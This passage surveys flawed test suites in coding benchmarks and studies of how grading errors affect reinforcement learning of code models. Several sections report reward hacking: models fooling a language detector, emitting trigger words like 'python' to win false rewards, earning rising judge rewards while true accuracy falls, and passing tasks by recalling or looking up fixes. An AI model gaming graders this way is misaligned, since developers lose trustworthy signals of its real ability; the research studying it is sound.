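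Some of the faults are unambiguous. The Decoder describes a task from the audit whose instructions call for one space but whose hidden test expects two. In another SWE-bench Pro task, from the software tool Flipt, the tests wrongly treat the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as false.

Some broken tasks make scores too high because their tests are too weak to reject wrong patches. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on failed attempts and so could miss tasks where wrong patches passed.

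If the engineers' figures are right, about 25% of the tasks had a fault other than weak tests. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most about 75%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of these tasks by guessing what the tests required, remembering the fix or finding it online.

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve checked individual verdicts from SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, the company chose 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Based on those judgements, the benchmark wrongly accepted 8.5% and wrongly rejected 24%.

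These are probably shares of all 900 attempts, since they add up to the roughly 32% of verdicts that Datacurve considered wrong. If 8.5% were a share of the wrong patches and 24% a share of the correct ones, the overall error rate would lie between those two figures. As shares of all attempts, they imply higher error rates within each group. For example, if 60% of the patches were correct, the tests would have rejected 40% of the correct patches and accepted 21% of the wrong ones.

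Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the same method gave error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. It used a model as the judge, so the model's own mistakes count as errors by the tests. Thirty tasks is also a small sample, even with 30 attempts at each, because one bad test can affect all the attempts at its task.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

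Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, published a repaired version in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the review, which used automated audits and 23 engineers. It led to changes in 391 tasks and the removal of 89. The other 251 received only the improvements to the grading program that applied to every task. The table counts each changed or dropped task once, under its main fault.

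| Fault | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup decides the result regardless of the patch | 247 | Rejects correct patches |
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | Rejects correct patches |
| The tests miss part of the change | 34 | Accepts incomplete patches |
| The instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
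| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Rejects correct patches |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but the share of wrong verdicts may be lower. In 223 of these tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading. For instance, the old setup might run every test in a large project when only one part mattered, and could run out of memory or time. A correct patch might still pass on most runs. The four rows about instructions and tests add up to 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

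In one of the 34 tasks with incomplete tests, the patch must add functions that store and retrieve data in a cache. The tests cover only failure cases, so a patch passes even if its storage function does nothing and its retrieval function always reports failure.

If a test required behaviour that the instructions didn't mention, Dan and colleagues added that behaviour to the instructions. They never rewrote a test to match the instructions. In one task, for example, the test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led two agents to produce "Sample.app", so the new instructions say to remove the ending. If a test depended on how the developers had written their code, they dropped the task, because explaining the test would have given away the solution.

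An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix checked each revised instruction by solving the task from the new text. The revision was kept only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the task is now solvable, but because only one engineer tried each task, the tests could still reject a different, equally valid solution.

On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the tests could have wrongly rejected its patches on at most 0.6% of them. This does not show how often the tests accepted incorrect patches.

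*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate project from 2026, made a smaller set of repairs. Aggarwal and Hu report that it started with 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102, including 75 whose tests were too narrow. It also stopped models from looking up the developers' fixes. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes then became failures, while 15 failures became passes.

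### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study comparing the tests' verdicts with those of maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The tests had accepted 265 and rejected 31. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who or what had written each patch.

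The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divided the models' results by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted merge scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

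The adjustment is rather uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw merge rate of 34% could mean an adjusted score between 43% and 63%.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the first two mean that the tests accepted a wrong program. A patch that ignores the project's style can still be correct, so the figure of one half probably overstates the false discovery rate.

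The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its accepted patches. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

Minor complaints don't explain the whole gap. When METR also counted every patch that maintainers considered at least 80% ready, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

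The study covers models from 2024 and 2025 that had one attempt each, while human developers can revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

### Why METR found few wrong rejections

METR's maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found valid patches for only one of the issues (3.7%). OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI, unlike METR, had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing.

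Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The tests for 15 of them reject every patch, and the tests for the other 85 judge every patch correctly. The table shows the results for three models that write correct patches for different shares of the tasks. Each model's share is the same in both groups.

| Correct patches | Score on the benchmark | Patches rejected | Share of rejected patches that are correct |
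|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 66 | 9% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 26% |
| 95% | 80.75% | 19.25 | 74% |

Every row uses the same tests, but a weak model fails mostly because its patches are wrong, and a strong model fails mostly because the tests are wrong. Reviewing only the tasks that a strong model fails, as OpenAI did, will therefore turn up a higher proportion of bad tests than reviewing the failures of weaker models.

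The two groups also asked different questions. METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was valid, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a valid patch. Tests may have that flaw even if every patch they have rejected so far was wrong. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 27 issues, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 18%.

### Finding unstated requirements automatically

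Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could find overly strict tests by reading them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each received the task description and the tests, but not the project's code or the reference fix. Each model judged whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass, then scored the task from 1 to 4.

| Score | What the tests check |
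|---|---|
| 1 | What the description states |
| 2 | Details that a careful reader would infer |
| 3 | One of several valid results, such as the exact text of an error message |
| 4 | How the developers wrote their fix, such as a private function or a special value |

A task counts as too strict if both models give it a score of at least 3. For instance, one issue in the web framework Django reports that a date field crashes when someone enters a huge year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return, but the test requires the text "0-0-0". A patch that returned what the user had typed would stop the crash but fail the test.

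Aggarwal and Hu measured the method's accuracy on 206 tasks that they had not used to write the prompt. It flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that human reviewers had found too strict (89%) and 4 of the 94 that seemed fair (4%). It did better on tasks from the original SWE-bench (97%) than on those from SWE-bench Pro (78%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the fair tasks, so requiring both models to agree prevented many false alarms.

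On the full benchmarks, the two models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. Applying the formula for correcting a pass rate, with the error rates above, changes these figures to about 21% for Verified and 42% for Pro. The Pro figure is less reliable because it uses the 4% false alarm rate from Verified. Both corrected figures also depend on the models doing as well on borderline tasks as on the clear cases in the validation set.

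Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. From the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, they took 2,186 patches for flagged tasks that had failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the issue didn't state. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired code, accept the reference fix and accept other patches that had passed before. The new tests accepted 61% of the failed patches.

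Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed these tests, 29% then passed, most of them on five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected patches from those tasks and found that, in four of the five, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. When the model was free to leave tests alone, it changed none of the unflagged ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the same model had been one of the judges.

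If all the patches that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are upper limits, because a loosened test can accept incorrect patches. One loosened test accepts any absolute file path containing "pylint", including "/tmp/pylint", which nothing in the issue justifies.

These results also fit the explanation of METR's low figure. The 30 submissions had 3,246 failed patches on tasks that both judges flagged or neither did, and 1,331 of those patches (41%) passed the looser tests. Even if the true share of wrong rejections is half that, it is far above 3.7%, as one would expect from stronger systems.

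The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge that can also open the project's files and run commands to decide whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The Qwen Team compared its verdicts with human labels and found the match harder to judge than clarity. Given example cases and the reference fix, the judge reached 76% precision and 87% recall on the match, compared with 100% and 83% on clarity. If precision here means the share of tasks judged to match that really do, about a quarter of the tasks that pass this filter still have mismatched tests.

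Showing the Qwen judge the reference fix raised its recall on the second question from 79% to 87% but lowered its precision from 79% to 76%. Aggarwal and Hu found no clear change in accuracy when they showed their judges the fix. The Qwen Team found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved.

### Finding wrong patches that pass

Tests from repositories can also be too weak. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task to stop Django from adding a table's default sort fields to the grouping of database results. A patch passed the tests even though it caused a fault in explicit sorting, which the tests didn't cover.

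*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such faults one patch at a time. An agent splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that an accepted patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A new test counts only if the reference fix passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then rejects the test if it checks something the task description doesn't require.

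Each check covers a weakness of the other. Running the reference fix should expose any wrong expected output in a test based only on the description. The second agent should notice if a test based only on the reference fix rejects code for harmless differences from that fix.

One accepted patch was for a task about assigning values to selected positions in a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3 and the program must write its values back in reverse order, the correct result is 3, 2, 1. The patch reads from the list while changing it. It first copies the 1 into the last position, overwriting the 3 it needs for the first position, so the result is 1, 2, 1. The benchmark's tests missed this error because they only assigned values from a separate list.

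Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 accepted patches from five benchmarks and refuted 34.4% of them. The three largest sets are below.

| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |

These shares are false discovery rates. The patches for the first two benchmarks came from GPT-5.6, while those for DeepSWE came from several models, so differences between the rows can reflect the models as well as the tests.

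The DeepSWE result conflicts with Datacurve's own audit. The 1,240 refuted patches are 20% of the DeepSWE attempts that Yao and colleagues considered, while Datacurve found that its tests wrongly accepted only 0.3%. The two audits covered different attempts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Datacurve's judge assessed each patch as a whole, whereas TestJack's agent checks the requirements one at a time and runs tests, so it is more likely to find small omissions.

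The two audits may also disagree about what the task requires. According to VentureBeat, DeepSWE's reference solutions add over five times as much code as SWE-bench Pro's, but its instructions are less than half as long. The instructions leave much more unsaid, so a reader has to decide which unstated behaviour the task requires.

A reduced version of TestJack audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE it refuted 64% of the accepted patches, but the full audit had refuted only about half of those refuted patches. Either the full audit missed many faults or the shared tests were too strict for some patches. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions for the difference. The 43.5% is therefore best treated as the result of one fairly strict interpretation of the instructions.

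SWE-ABS, an older method, adds tests before any patches are examined and bases the expected results on the reference fix. Aggarwal and Hu report that it rejects about 20% of the accepted patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, compared with 7.6% for TestJack on patches from a different model. Some of those extra rejections may be wrong, because the reference fix contains choices that the issue leaves open.

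Repairing a test that rejects correct patches can make it accept incorrect ones, and vice versa. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in less common programming languages, gives an example of each kind of repair. One test required text in a particular internal form that the task never mentioned, and three patches from Claude Opus passed after the repair. Another test missed five places that a patch had failed to clean up, and a broader version of the test rejected that patch.

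### Disputed verdicts on security

Running an attack can settle whether a patch is safe. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare security tests written by developers with those written by a model. Each task is to implement a feature that developers once implemented with a security hole. The developers' tests check the later repair, while the model's tests try attacks and check that they have no effect.

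The researchers ran the developers' suite and the model's suite on 2,450 patches that worked as intended apart from any security faults. The suites agreed on 2,271 of them. For the other 179, the researchers ran an attack on each patch and checked the verdict by hand. The developers' suite was wrong in 136 cases and the model's in 43.

| Error | Developers' tests | Model's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure patches rejected, of 635 | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
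| Vulnerable patches accepted, of 1,815 | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |

Like *CP-Agent*, the paper calls a wrong rejection a "false positive". Of the 106 wrong rejections by the developers' tests, 68 came from tests that required a detail of the original repair. For example, a website can stop an unauthorised visitor by refusing the request or by redirecting the visitor to another page, but a test written for one method may reject the other. The developers' tests rejected every secure patch on 33 of the 183 tasks that had at least one, while the model's tests did so on four.

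The true error rates may be higher for both suites. Wang, Zhao and colleagues assumed a verdict was correct whenever the two suites agreed, so a bug that both suites missed doesn't count as an error for either.

Most wrong acceptances by the developers' tests happened because a test covered only one input or one route into the program. For the model's tests, the most common cause was that a test never observed the vulnerable behaviour, often because it had replaced part of the program with a simple stand-in.

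### Grading by maintainers' standards

METR's study suggests grading patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around that question. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the criteria include correctness, the quality of the patch's own tests, adherence to the task's scope, style and the project's conventions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader combines hidden tests with a rubric of criteria written by the project's maintainers.

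A rubric can catch a patch that works but would be hard to maintain, which hidden tests rarely do. It can also make grading more consistent than asking a maintainer for an overall decision, since METR's reviewers turned down nearly a third of the human fixes their projects had merged. But a rubric doesn't by itself correct an overly strict hidden test, so a valid patch that fails such a test still loses credit.

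Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%. An earlier version, Claude Fable 5.1, had solved 99.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. FrontierCode's tasks are also harder, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how many working patches a maintainer would turn down.

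## What grading errors do to models trained on test results

Wrong verdicts distort benchmark scores, and in RLVR they also change the model being trained. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO compares a group of programs, often 8 or 16, for the same problem. Each program gets a reward, usually 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from it and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the program's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes such programs more or less likely.

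If the suite accepts two of eight programs, each accepted program has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A suite that rejects everything, as many of the original CodeContests suites nearly do, therefore wastes computing time but doesn't mislead the model. A single false positive can do more harm because, on a problem the model can't solve, the one wrong program accepted gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

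### How accurate the verdicts must be

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens if the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct. The direction of training then depends on a single number, known in statistics as Youden's J:

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{false positive rate}$$

A perfect suite has J = 1, and one that accepts programs at random has J = 0. The earlier example suite, with a TPR of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10, has J = 0.85. J also equals TPR + TNR − 1, the denominator in the formula for correcting a pass rate. When J = 0, therefore, training has no signal and the pass rate can't be corrected.

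On average, a correct program earns a reward equal to the TPR and a wrong one earns the false positive rate, so J is the average difference between them. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, the difference in advantage is J/σ. If p is the share of the model's programs for a problem that are wrong, and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the theory p changes at the rate

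$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong programs die out (J above zero) or take over (J below zero). When half the programs are correct, the suite with J = 0.85 gives correct programs an average advantage of 1.70 over wrong ones, compared with 2 for a perfect suite, so training moves about 85% as fast. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, errors mainly affect how quickly the model learns, not where it ends up.

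J can be negative on one problem even if its average over the dataset is high. In the earlier vote on sums of two positive even numbers, the expected output for the number 2 was wrong. Every correct program fails that test and the flawed ones pass, so training on that problem would teach the model the mistake.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of the problems' own tests as correct and flipped some of them at random. They trained the model five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps per run, with groups of eight programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

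| J | False positive rate | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change of direction at zero is clear, and a J of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The evidence that noisy training eventually catches up is weaker, because the runs with J = 0.3 and 0.7 were still behind when training stopped, and nobody ran them longer.

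In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which the equation can explain. On a problem that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the difference in advantage between correct and wrong programs is 1.56 if the suite makes only false negatives and 0.68 if it makes only false positives. If one program in a group of eight is correct, a suite with a 70% false positive rate also passes about five of the seven wrong ones, so the correct program is one of about six that pass.

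Rad and colleagues instead relate the result to how quickly errors disappear late in training. But their equations imply that the suite that makes only false positives would do better in that phase, which is the opposite of what they measured.

### Flipping verdicts at random

Plesner and colleagues studied whether it matters how the errors are grouped. They trained models on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The results for one problem form a table with a row for each of the model's 16 attempts and a column for each test. They flipped passes to failures, and failures to passes, in four ways:

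- each result separately
- all the results of one attempt
- the results of one test for every attempt
- the whole table

Each kind of flip had a 10% chance, and the random errors were redrawn every time a problem came up. The figures below are average rewards on 90 validation problems at the last checkpoint the runs had in common, scored with the unflipped tests.

| What an error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
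|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole table | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every attempt | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test, for one attempt | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one attempt | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of these settings had only one or two training runs, so their exact order by harm is uncertain. But errors that hit the whole group did less harm than errors that hit single attempts. The mildest case was flipping the whole table, which turns each reward r into 1 − r and exactly reverses every advantage. With a 15% chance of a flip, 85 of 100 visits to the problem push the model in the right direction and 15 push it equally hard in the wrong one, so on average 70% of the signal survives, which explains why the harm was mild. This matches the theory, in which flipping 15% of verdicts in both directions gives J = 0.7.

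Flipping the verdict on a single attempt changes its rank within the group, so the comparison can be wrong without being fully reversed. A sandbox crash causes this kind of error because it fails one attempt without affecting the others.

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-table flips with three to six training runs of Qwen3 8B at each error rate. Zhang describes such noise as nearly harmless at rates up to 15%. At 15%, the best score was 0.8 percentage points lower than with error-free training, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 1.0 higher. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and about 8 points at 40%.

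A 50% flip rate should leave no information about which code is correct, yet the best score still rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for failing to provide a code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers. This penalty may also account for some of the apparent tolerance to flips at lower rates.

The experiments also covered 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but their design can't show which error is worse, because each error affected a whole group of attempts at once. Whether every failure becomes a pass or every pass becomes a failure, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

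When a language model replaced the tests and predicted whether each one would pass, the errors were no longer random. The best score with a 30-billion-parameter judge was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was tested in only one run, but this is a warning that a model may learn to earn high rewards instead of solving the task.

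### When the same wrong program always passes

Random flips differ from the errors of a real suite, which accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose the suite for Backspace has only the four example tests, and a program that just checks whether s ends in t appears in a group with a correct one. Both get the same advantage, so training on that suite can't teach the model to prefer the correct one. Random flips at a 10% rate would reward the wrong program one time in ten and penalise it the rest of the time.

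Zhang tested how such repeated errors affect a model by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. One set of runs took its rewards from the original tests, and the other used only the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. The two sets were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps and groups of eight programs. Zhang then graded all the models with extra tests on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 tasks of HumanEval+. He fixed the main analysis in advance and decided he would treat a loss of up to 1.5 percentage points as minor.

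The models trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the original tests, and at 95% confidence their lead was at most 0.75 points. But the models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, so a developer watching only that reward would have thought those models were much better.

The small gap is limited evidence that weak tests do little harm, because neither group improved much. Both gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. With longer or more effective training, weak tests could make a larger difference.

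### What the false positives contained

To find out which kinds of programs had earned the extra reward, Zhang classified all 2,821 recorded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. Some tests rejected correct code, some used illegal inputs, and some required one of several reasonable conventions. Other programs had only hit a resource limit.

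The share of genuine errors started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang examined more of the disputed cases. The experiment therefore compares a weak suite with a stricter one that is also faulty. The stricter suite's faults may have held back the models trained on the extra tests, but the final grading also used extra tests, which should have favoured those models.

False positives stayed about as common throughout training, making up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so in those groups training reinforced only programs that fail the extra tests. The model still did not converge on particular wrong programs. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different.

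The models already made the same mistakes before training. Zhang took 11 tasks with persistent false positives and sampled programs from the models before they were trained. On nine of the tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs before training as after. He concludes that the weak tests selected existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones.

Tasks with weak tests are easy to find before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model before training and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

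Two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families, gave similar results. The genuinely wrong share was 45% for one and 63% for the other, though Zhang checked the second figure less thoroughly. He also trained both models for 800 steps and found no increase in false positives, but only the DeepSeek-Coder runs were precise enough to rule out a modest one.

On held-out tasks with weak original tests, the first model gained 1.6 points less from training with the original tests than with the extra ones. The DeepSeek-Coder model showed the opposite pattern, so there is no consistent sign of damage on these tasks. Because all three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and MBPP tasks are short, the results are weak evidence about large models that train for much longer on difficult problems, where exploiting a weak test may be easier than solving the task.

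### Mistakes that pay on every problem

Repeated errors did much more damage in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the correct answer was always known. With a perfect grader, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then built particular mistakes into the grader.

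| Mistake in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
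| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

A model can learn to avoid a consistent false negative. When the grader rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. After these changes, both models learned arithmetic.

Consistent false positives can stop a model from learning. When the grader accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly every group had a uniform verdict and progress stopped. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the harm was limited because a model can say it and still calculate properly. When the trigger was "python", however, the models began writing Python-like code and inventing its output instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked.

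Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases to see which ones cause collapse. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and how answers containing it scored under a perfect grader compared with other answers. Common phrases caused collapse if they were associated with wrong answers and a plateau if they were associated with right ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

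The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In one test, the grader accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse than when it accepted both, probably because they learned to miss in that direction. J is also a poor predictor if measured only at the start of training, because the false positive rate can rise as the model changes.

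The contrast with Zhang's result probably comes from how many problems each mistake was rewarded on. Saying "python" was rewarded on every problem, so the model could learn it as a single habit. The MBPP false positives were different wrong programs for different tasks, and a mistake in handling dates doesn't help a program pass sorting tests. But code graders can also have general weaknesses, such as the ProgramBench tests that checked only for a normal exit. A suite with a few percent of these general errors may be more dangerous for training than MBPP's many unrelated gaps.

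Using a perfect grader on one training step in ten prevented most of the plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. The equivalent for code would be to run a large, slow test suite on some training steps and a small one on the rest, but Egashira and colleagues did not test this.

### Gains from better tests

In the CodeContests+ study, Wang and colleagues compared the old and new tests by training Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model than Zhang's. They fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One run used the original CodeContests tests and the other used CodeContests+HQ, the filtered part of the new dataset. A program received +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over 15 attempts.

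| Difficulty | Original tests | CodeContests+ tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The gain on medium problems is the most convincing, since failures there fell by about an eighth. Wang and colleagues give no error margins, and the gains on easy and hard problems are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The comparison also doesn't show which improvement in the tests helped. The new tests catch more wrong programs and also accept many correct ones that the old tests rejected, so fewer groups consist entirely of rejected programs. Some of the gain may therefore come from problems the model had learned almost nothing from before. If so, the gain would not conflict with Zhang's small effect, because MBPP's original tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs.

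### Credit for each test passed

A developer can also change how test results become a reward. If one test in a suite of 20 has a wrong expected output, all-or-nothing grading gives every correct program 0. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives a correct program 0.95, probably still the highest reward among the attempts at that problem. Partial credit also provides a training signal on hard problems where no attempt passes every test.

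In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward*, Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards on 3,521 training problems, with 16 attempts per problem and 768 training steps. They trained models with GRPO and with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 on the test problems, in percent.

| Model and method | All or nothing: pass@1 / pass@16 | Share of tests: pass@1 / pass@16 |
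|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 57.6 | 40.9 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 58.8 | 40.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 30.5 | 22.8 / 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit helped the first model learn faster early on, but by the end pass@1 was about the same or lower, and pass@16 was about 2 points lower in every comparison. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, nor did switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards after the first third of training.

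The reward was fine-grained enough to be useful, since nearly half of the attempts in groups with differing rewards scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li, Liu and colleagues took 392 problems on which no attempt had passed every test, applied one training update with this reward for each, and checked whether the update made a known correct solution more likely. On average, the solution's likelihood barely changed.

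They then had a language model sort the failed attempts into those that needed a small repair and those that took a wrong approach. On 57.4% of the problems, partial credit made at least one program with a wrong approach more likely and at least one repairable program less likely, and such opposing changes largely cancel out. In the grid problem described earlier, the brute-force program scored higher than an attempt that was closer to a real solution but had a logic error.

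These results suggest that partial credit won't raise a model's final level when the tests are sound, but they leave open whether it helps when many tests are wrong. Three quarters of the training set was LeetCode problems, whose tests the dataset's makers had checked against known solutions, so correct programs rarely needed partial credit to protect them from wrong tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) proposes a graded reward designed to allow for mistakes in the tests. Its method writes faulty programs, generates tests to expose them, and then uses this reward with those tests. A fair trial would train one model with such a reward and another with all-or-nothing grading on the same faulty suites, then score both with better suites.
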